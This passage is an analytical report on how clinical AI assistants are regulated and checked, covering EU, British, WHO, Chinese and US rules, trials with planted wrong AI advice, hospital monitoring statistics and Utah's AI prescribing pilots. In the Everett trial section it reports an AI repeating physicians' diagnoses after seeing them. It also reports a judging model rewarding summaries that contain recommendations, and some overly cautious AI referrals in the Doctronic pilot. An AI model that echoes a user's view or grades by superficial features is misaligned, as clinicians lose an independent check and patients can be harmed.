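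A third product was used to test whether a language model can judge another model's radiology summaries. Two radiologists each reviewed 70 of the judging model's scores. They agreed with it on accuracy in 105 of 140 reviews (75%) and on completeness in 91 (65%). The judging model also gave higher scores to summaries that included recommendations, whether or not the recommendations were appropriate. The MHRA warns that this kind of checking can be circular, because one model may reinforce another's errors. This is a good reason to ask vendors whether people or software counted their products' hallucinations.

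### Gaps in the British rules, and who is filling them

The pilot found that the 2002 regulations don't mention explainability or transparency, and that the accepted standards for risk management include no agreed way to handle hallucination. The MHRA concludes that guidance should encourage retrieval augmentation and set high-level expectations for explanations, with examples for different users. It also wants more attention to reports from the field, because rare hallucinations may not appear in tests before sale. Users and manufacturers don't use the existing reporting schemes enough.

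These recommendations come from a pilot report, which has no legal force. MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026) describes a second phase, which ran from April 2025 to March 2026 and worked with seven more technologies, including software that writes clinical notes. That phase led to a call for guidance on plans that specify in advance how a device may change.

Both phases fed into the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare. According to MHRA's *AI Airlock*, the commission brought together clinicians, regulators and technology companies to advise the agency. The commission can recommend a new framework, but a supplier's legal duties change only when the government amends the regulations, and regulators' expectations change when the MHRA issues guidance.

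NHS England's requirements are more concrete. Its clinical safety standard DCB0129 covers the software's supplier, and DCB0160 covers the organisation that uses it. Both organisations must appoint a clinical safety officer, list the foreseeable hazards with the measures against them, and write a safety case. A hospital therefore can't rely on the supplier's assessment alone. It has to consider, for instance, whether its own system sends the assistant up-to-date kidney test results. In its 2025 guidance on AI scribes, which turn consultations into notes, NHS England applies these standards and expects clinicians to review the generated text. It also warns that a scribe that summarises with generative AI is likely to be a medical device.

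### The World Health Organization and China

In January 2024, the World Health Organization (WHO) published guidance with more than 40 non-binding recommendations on large multimodal models, which accept several kinds of input, such as text and images. The WHO recommends that governments have a regulator assess and approve models intended for health care, and require independent audits of widely used models after release. It also recommends that developers design models for well-defined tasks that they can perform accurately and reliably. A guideline assistant with a fixed database could meet that description, but a chatbot that answers any medical question could hardly do so.

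China has stricter rules on the doctor's role. In 2022, its National Health Commission issued rules for online care that bar AI software from replacing a doctor in diagnosis and treatment, and from generating prescriptions automatically. An assistant may still inform a doctor who makes the decision and writes the prescription. The same rules require providers to keep the text, audio and video of online consultations for at least three years, six times the EU's minimum for AI logs.

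China's 2023 measures on generative AI require providers to take steps to make generated content more accurate and reliable. The measures apply to services for the public, so they may not cover a tool that a hospital runs only for its own staff. Since September 2025, separate rules have required labels on AI-generated content.

### One assistant under six sets of rules

Suppose a company sells an assistant that answers clinicians' questions about their patients and cites its sources. These are the main requirements that bear on checking:

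| Rules | What the maker must document | What the user must see | What someone must log |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU device rules, now | Intended purpose, risks and clinical evidence | Instructions with known risks and limits | Incidents and monitoring data, not every answer |
| EU AI Act, from August 2028 | Also accuracy, data and oversight measures | Expected accuracy and help in interpreting the output | Events needed to trace risks, for at least six months |
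| Great Britain | Intended purpose, risks and evidence, plus a safety case for the NHS | Instructions for use | Incidents, plus foreseeable hazards for the NHS |
| United States, if exempt | Purpose, method, data and validation | The basis for each recommendation | Nothing under the exemption |
| WHO guidance, voluntary | Performance on well-defined tasks | Clear information about limits and risks | Results of independent audits |
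| China | Steps to improve accuracy, if the service is public | A label on AI-generated text, if the service is public | Online consultations, for at least three years |

The British "hazard log" lists what might go wrong, such as the assistant taking a dose from the wrong table, but doesn't record what the assistant told a particular doctor on a particular day.

Like the FDA's guidance, the European, British and international rules set no maximum hallucination rate and don't require each cited source to support the sentence that cites it. A maker could comply with all of them and still sell an assistant with poor citation precision, as long as it documented the weakness and any regulator involved accepted the risk.

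### Catching an error or reconstructing it

The American exemption relies on what the doctor can see before she acts, and the AI Act adds a log for people who investigate afterwards. In the hypothetical case of the patient with poor kidney function, a tool that displayed its basis would show the doctor which dosing table it had used. She could notice that the table was for healthy kidneys and prescribe the right dose. A log would come too late to help that patient, but it would let the developer discover that the search kept fetching the wrong table and fix this for later patients.

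How much it helps to show doctors the basis for an answer, or to keep a log, depends on whether errors repeat. Suppose, in an invented example, that the assistant would give 40 patients a wrong dose over a year. If doctors who see the basis catch half of the errors, 20 patients still receive a wrong dose. Now suppose doctors catch none, but the fifth case leads to an investigation. If all 40 errors share one cause, investigators can use the log to find and fix it, and only 5 patients receive a wrong dose. If each error has a different cause, fixing one doesn't prevent the others, and showing the basis protects far more patients. Language models seem to produce both repeated and one-off errors, so a hospital should want both protections.

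Each also depends on people, because the doctor has to look at the displayed basis and someone has to suspect the assistant for the log to help. The pilot found a pattern of over-reliance on AI at one of two hospitals where it monitored chest X-ray software. Fatigue and time pressure were among the causes, and they also make a doctor less likely to open a source.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs are insufficient because they record inputs, outputs and versions, while many failures come from how people and software share the work. For instance, the software may be designed for a doctor to check its answers, while the doctor assumes they have already been checked. A fuller log might record whether the doctor opened the dosing table and whether she changed the dose. This would help an investigation a lot, but it would also let an employer monitor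 its doctors closely. A record that the table was opened also doesn't prove that anyone read it.

### Objections that the duties are vague or burdensome

The complaint about vagueness is largely justified. Makers must provide "sufficiently transparent" operation and an "appropriate" degree of traceability, and if an assistant accepts any question, they have no obvious single accuracy figure to put in its instructions. Legislators can reply that a list of requirements suited to software that reads mammograms would be wrong for a guideline assistant, so the details belong in technical standards. Those standards are late, and the European Union cites this as a main reason for postponing the duties. The European Commission must also publish guidelines by August 2027, a year before the duties start, on how to combine the AI Act with product law.

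One objection to the AI Act is that it makes manufacturers of medical devices repeat work, since they already manage risks, document their software and monitor it after sale. The European Union replies that the Act addresses risks specific to AI, such as unpredictable behaviour, and complements device law without duplicating it. NSF's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), a summary of official guidance, notes that makers can build the new duties into their existing processes.

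The omnibus nevertheless requires the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where device law already protects people equally well, so that it can limit the matching AI Act duties. CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* reports that the Council, which represents the member states, presents this as a way to reduce duplication and compliance costs. Limiting the duties seems reasonable for risk management, where the two laws overlap. It would be harder to justify for logs, because device law doesn't generally require an assistant to record its individual answers.

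## Checking and monitoring answers in daily clinical work

Logs and displayed sources help only if somebody reads them. In daily practice, that is usually the doctor who asked the question, and she has little time to check them while a patient is waiting.

### How physicians use AI

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covers 1,692 US physicians who responded in January and February 2026. Its summary puts professional use of AI at over 80%. The detailed results show that 72% use AI for at least one purpose and another 9% weren't sure which AI uses their practice offers, so 72% is the better figure. These were the main clinical uses:

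| Use | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of medical research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Chart summaries | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% |
| Help with diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

Use of research summaries grew fastest, and they are harder to check than visit notes. A doctor can compare a note with her memory of the visit, but she often asks for a research summary because she doesn't know the answer.

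The survey covers what physicians look for when choosing a tool, and half of those who answered that question named peer-reviewed literature. It has no results on how they check individual answers. Developers could easily count how often users open a cited article, but no such count seems to be public. The best evidence on checking therefore comes from experiments in which the researchers knew the advice was wrong.

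### Trials with deliberately wrong advice

In *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*, the physician Bihorac (2026) describes a trial in Lahore, Pakistan, in which Ihsan Qazi and colleagues planted an error in the AI's advice to physicians. The physicians read about a 55-year-old woman with drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and weakness that got worse during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease of the connection between nerves and muscles. The AI suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which is fatal, and cited a muscle test that was not in the case.

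All 44 physicians in one study had taken a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its answers. Each worked through six written cases and could consult GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, three of GPT-4o's six suggestions contained errors. This group averaged 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given only accurate suggestions.

The average difference of 11.6 points understates how much a wrong suggestion lowered scores. If the difference came entirely from the three flawed cases, scores on those cases were about 23 points lower. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably even larger.

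Everyone in this trial took 20 hours of AI training, far more than most doctors are likely to get, and automation bias still had a large effect. The physician Ashoo (2026) reports in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* that the training made no difference to this bias, but the trial can't show that because it had no untrained group. In the American Medical Association's survey, 27% of physicians had received no AI training, and only 11% of the rest had received "a lot".

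Bihorac also describes a larger American study from 2023, led by Sarah Jabbour, in which 457 clinicians assessed patients with acute respiratory failure. When they saw predictions from a systematically biased AI, their diagnostic accuracy was 11.3 percentage points lower than without AI. Adding heatmaps of the chest X-ray areas the AI had used recovered little of the loss. The AI was not a language model, but the result is a reason not to rely on heatmaps to expose errors.

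In a study that Ashoo summarises from *npj Digital Medicine* (September 2026), junior clinicians looked for hallucinations in medical information that GPT-4o had written for simulated encounters. They detected 15.8% of the hallucinations, and 13% of the clinicians detected none. The group did no better when the clinical stakes were higher.

Experienced doctors might catch more, but if each reviewer caught only 15.8% of hallucinations, five working independently would still miss 42% (0.842⁵). Hospital checks are not independent, because a pharmacist who receives an invented dose sees it as a doctor's decision.

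### Whether a doctor's errors and a chatbot's errors add up

According to Seugling (2026), in *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up*, a late-2026 paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine* argues that a clinician's reasoning errors add to a chatbot's rather than cancelling them out. The JAMA paper is apparently the review by W. Michael Brode that Bihorac cites, which advises doctors to form their own assessment before they consult AI.

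An invented example shows what is at stake. A doctor working alone is wrong in 20% of cases, the chatbot is wrong in 10%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both are wrong in only 2% of cases, so a doctor who could always tell which of them was right would be wrong 2% of the time. If she instead keeps all her own mistakes and also adopts all of the chatbot's, her error rate is

$$1-(1-0.20)(1-0.10)=28\%$$

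The benefit therefore depends on what she does when the two disagree. The trials with wrong advice support the pessimistic view. But in the trial by Wu and colleagues, physicians wrote better plans when they could use GPT-5.4. So errors don't always accumulate, at least when the model is good and nobody has tampered with its advice.

A chatbot may also be less likely to disagree once it has seen a physician's diagnosis. Bihorac describes a randomised trial by Everett and other researchers at Stanford and Microsoft, in which 70 physicians worked through written cases and gave their opinion either before or after the AI. In an exploratory analysis of 58 exchanges, an AI that had seen the physician's three diagnoses repeated all three in 48% of its answers. When the AI went first, the two lists shared all three diagnoses in only 3%. Some of the agreement may have been justified, because physicians'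 diagnoses are often sensible. But a doctor who wants a second opinion should probably leave her own diagnosis out of the question, along with guesses like the referral's "cellulitis" in the case of the swollen calf.

Doctors and models may also be prone to the same mistakes. Petrova (2025), in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*, reports on a study in which models showed cognitive biases seen in doctors, often more strongly than the doctors did. If the chatbot in the invented example made errors only in cases that the doctor also got wrong, both would be wrong in 10% of cases instead of 2%, and their agreement would be much less reassuring.

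### A checking routine, and the evidence for each step

| Step | Error it can expose | Evidence that the step helps |
|---|---|---|
| Form a view before reading the answer | A suggestion that displaces the doctor's own judgement | Two experiments, with no clear gain in accuracy |
| Compare facts about the patient with the record | An invented drug, symptom or test | Expert advice |
| Look up doses and interactions in an independent reference | A dose for the wrong kind of patient | Expert advice |
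| Open the cited source | A real article that doesn't support the claim | Audits show that the error is common, but not how many doctors would catch it |
| Look at the image | An invented finding or a wrong side | Indirect evidence from studies of radiologists |
| Record what was observed, inferred and verified | An AI statement that later readers take for a fact | Expert advice |

Forming a view before seeing the AI's opinion is the step with the most direct tests, and the results are disappointing. In Everett's trial, physicians averaged 85% when the AI gave the first opinion and 82% when they did, a difference that chance could explain. In another experiment that Bihorac cites, 48 physicians listened to recorded heart sounds while an AI became less and less reliable. Recording their own judgement first did not improve their overall accuracy. The step still has a purpose, because a doctor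 needs her own view to notice that she disagrees with the AI, but writing down a diagnosis doesn't ensure that she acts on the disagreement.

It may matter more for people who are still learning. Bihorac describes a trial in which fourth-year medical students in China had an AI that gave answers on request, an AI that only asked them to explain their reasoning, or no AI. A week after the researchers withdrew the tools, 24.6% of the students who had started with the questioning AI solved a difficult case, compared with 14.4% of those who had started with the answering AI and 9% of those who had no AI. This was a single case, and the analysis left out 107 of the 496 students. Still, today's students will have to check AI answers as clinicians, and 70% of physicians in the American Medical Association's survey were somewhat or very concerned that trainees would lose skills.

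Checking patient facts against the record would have caught the ALS suggestion, because the muscle test was not in the case. This check becomes more important as assistants connect to patient records. On 3 December 2026, OpenEvidence announced that it would offer every US practice a free version that can draw on the patient's chart. Seugling advises doctors to check whatever the assistant takes from the chart against the original.

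Seugling also recommends checking the dose before opening the source. That order suits a doctor with little time, since a dose takes about a minute to look up and a wrong one can do immediate harm. The reference has to be a drug label or a formulary, because a second chatbot may have learned the same mistake from the same text.

Checking a source can take anywhere from a minute to an hour. A doctor can quickly confirm that a reference contains the claim, but Ashoo points out that a conclusion drawn from several sources can be wrong even when each cited statement is right. There is little direct evidence on whether physicians notice such errors.

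A radiologist should look at the image before reading the software's draft. The Jabbour study suggests that looking only at the areas the software highlights is a poor substitute.

The last step, based on advice from Bahamonde, protects the next person who reads the record. A doctor who writes "AI summary mentions a penicillin allergy, not confirmed with patient" gives her colleagues a reason to check. If she writes only "penicillin allergy", they may give the patient worse antibiotics for years, even if the allergy isn't real.

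### When checking takes longer than the tool saves

Ashoo asks why anyone should use an AI if the physician must read the studies, weigh them and reach her own conclusion to know whether its answer is correct. The objection seems right for a full check. Suppose an assistant saves four minutes on each of 20 questions a day, or 80 minutes in all. Checking every answer for ten minutes would take 200 minutes, so the doctor would finish two hours later than without the assistant.

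She can avoid this by checking answers in proportion to their risk. If four of the 20 answers concern decisions that could seriously harm a patient, she can spend ten minutes on each of those and one minute on each of the others. The checks then take 56 minutes, and she still saves 24 minutes overall. These figures are invented, but a hospital could measure its own.

Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people, allows some use of AI in its annual wellness visits. Seugling reports that under guidance from November 2026, AI may collect the patient's history, reconcile medication lists and draft a prevention plan, and the clinician reviews each item. Medicare does not currently accept AI for the cognitive assessment or for routine measurements such as blood pressure.

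Letting doctors decide how closely to check each answer has two problems. The junior clinicians in the *npj Digital Medicine* study were no better at finding hallucinations when more was at stake, which suggests that people don't automatically check dangerous answers more carefully. A wrong answer can also look less risky than the truth. "Cellulitis" sounds routine, so a doctor who checks in proportion to the apparent risk would hardly check it, although the patient may have a blood clot. A hospital should therefore define high-risk categories in advance, based on the question instead of the answer. They might include insulin, blood thinners, doses for children or for patients with poor kidney function, any advice to stop a drug, and any symptom that could be an emergency.

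### What professional bodies expect

Doctors' organisations insist that physicians stay in charge. Owens (2026), in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, reports that the American Medical Association published a framework in August 2026 that keeps doctors central to patient care. On 1 October, a day after the health secretary praised AI second opinions, the association and five specialty organisations issued a joint statement, published by the American College of Physicians as *Statement from leading physician organizations on the role of augmented intelligence* (2026). Littrell (2026), in *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed*, reports their objection that portraying AI as smarter than physicians diminishes physicians' expertise.

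These groups have an interest in the answer, and the best models now often outscore physicians on written cases. But the groups' position doesn't depend on doctors knowing more than the models. A doctor can examine the patient and notice that the record is wrong, which a model that sees only text can't do.

In the association's survey, 88% of physicians said it was important for a trusted body to validate a tool's safety and efficacy and monitor it over time. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published voluntary guidance with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. The guidance recommends that hospitals set up AI governance, monitor the quality of AI tools after introducing them and report AI-related safety events confidentially. The patient safety organisation ECRI ranked the use of AI chatbots in medicine as the top health technology hazard of 2026, according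 to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*.

The Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license and discipline doctors, has the strictest position on responsibility. Its 2024 policy, which Ashoo quotes, holds physicians ultimately responsible for using AI and accountable for any resulting harm. The policy accepts that physicians may be unable to explain how the system reached its recommendation, but they must still justify their own decisions. That requirement is reasonable, because a physician can justify a dose from the drug's label without knowing anything about the model. Blaming physicians alone for harm is harder to defend. If trained physicians routinely miss planted errors, holding them solely accountable won't make them catch more. The American Medical Association wants developers and health care organisations to share the responsibility.

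### How malpractice law treats reliance on an AI answer

To win a malpractice claim in the United States, a patient generally must show that the doctor failed to act as a reasonably careful doctor would have in the same situation, and that this failure injured the patient. Courts have decided few cases about AI answers, so nobody can be sure how they will apply this test.

In the hypothetical case of the wrong kidney dose, "the assistant gave me that number" would probably be a weak defence, because a careful doctor would have checked the label. A doctor who rejects AI advice could also face questions. If the assistant had warned of a blood clot and she sent the man with the swollen calf home, his lawyer could point to the saved warning. It would help her if she had written down why she disagreed. The standard doctors are held to may also change as tools become common, because it depends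 on what careful doctors do.

When the American Medical Association asked physicians to rank seven regulatory actions that would increase their trust in AI, clear liability rules ranked highest on average, and 31% of respondents ranked them first.

### What a hospital can monitor

A doctor sees one wrong answer at a time, but a hospital can discover that the same error keeps coming back. There are four main ways to find out:

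1. Before introducing a tool, staff test it on the hospital's own past cases. Some should contain planted errors, and others unusual but true details as controls.
2. Staff record which version of the model, instructions and document collection was running on each date, and repeat the test whenever one of them changes.
3. Clinicians review a random sample of real answers every month, together with the patient's record.
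4. Anyone who finds an error can report it with the question, the answer and the time, so that investigators can find the version and the retrieved passages.

A random sample of answers gives an error rate, but it can easily miss a rare and dangerous error. Incident reports can catch such an error if somebody notices it, but they can't give an error rate because nobody knows how many errors went unreported. A fall in reports may mean only that staff have stopped looking for errors.

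The hospital should also decide in advance what result would make it suspend the tool. Suppose that reviewers check 200 answers a month and normally find serious errors in 1%, or about two. If the hospital suspends the tool whenever they find six or more, chance alone will cause a suspension about once in five years. If an update triples the error rate to 3%, there is about a 55% chance in any month that reviewers will find enough errors to trigger a suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products* requires a similar plan from companies that want to test health care AI. They must name the indicators they will monitor and explain how they would return to an earlier phase if results got worse.

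### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah can temporarily relax specific rules for an AI product under supervision. Its first prescribing pilot began in January 2026 with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The AI may not start a patient on a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances.

In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the state's AI prescribing pilot. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the board wanted the pilot suspended because renewing a prescription requires a fresh look at doses, side effects and interactions. The state replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), pointing out that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation.

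Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal for 72% of requests and referred the other 28% to a physician. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals and judged 31% of the referrals overly cautious. When a reviewer wanted more information before a renewal, a second physician looked at the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two approved.

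The 91% figure is more informative because a second physician looked only at cases in which the first had hesitated, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they could have missed a fact that the AI didn't ask about. The state has started an independent review.

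The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's early status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, records that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident after about three months. This is weak evidence of safety, because a patient whose blood pressure drug needed a change might go much longer than three months before feeling ill.

According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, is also concerned that the contract is unclear about Doctronic's accountability if an error injures a patient. She warns of "scope creep", in which a company makes major changes to an accepted tool without the scrutiny the tool first received.

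### Sampling arithmetic from the acne pilot

In October 2026 Utah went further and let an AI from Nolla Health issue first prescriptions, for acne. Adults fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that the AI handles only mild to moderate acne and treatments for the skin's surface. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes the stages:

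| Stage | Patients | Review by physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation |

To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

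A perfect record in the first stage would still leave room for a fairly high error rate. By the same arithmetic as for the FDA's proposed studies, no errors in 100 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. This assumes that the reviewers notice every error. If they notice only a share *d*, the highest compatible rate *p* after *n* cases is roughly

$$p\approx\frac{3}{n\,d}$$

| Cases without a detected error | Reviewers notice every error | Reviewers notice half |
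|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 6% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.2% |

If reviewers detected only 15.8% of errors, as the junior clinicians did, finding no errors in 100 cases would still be compatible with an error rate of about 19%. Two physicians checking an acne prescription should catch a much larger share of errors, especially if they choose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice.

However, the pilot can meet its 95% target with five disagreements in 100 cases, a result compatible with a true disagreement rate of about 10%. It could also meet the condition of no serious adverse events even if the treatment sometimes caused them. If the treatment seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, there would be a 90% chance of seeing no such harm in the first 100 patients and a 61% chance in the first 500.

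In the third stage, each error has a one in ten chance of being in the sample. If the AI makes *k* errors in a month, the chance that the sample includes at least one is

$$1-0.9^{k}$$

With two errors this is only 19%, and reaching 90% takes 22 errors. The rule that a physician reviews every side effect should catch some of the other errors, if patients report their side effects.

That may be acceptable for acne creams, which seldom cause serious harm. It would be much riskier for a drug like insulin, because a single wrong dose can kill. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that he hopes to extend the programme to patients from the age of 13, and sees promise in using it to treat urinary infections and influenza. Results from five hundred adults with acne would provide almost no evidence of how safely the AI could treat those infections.
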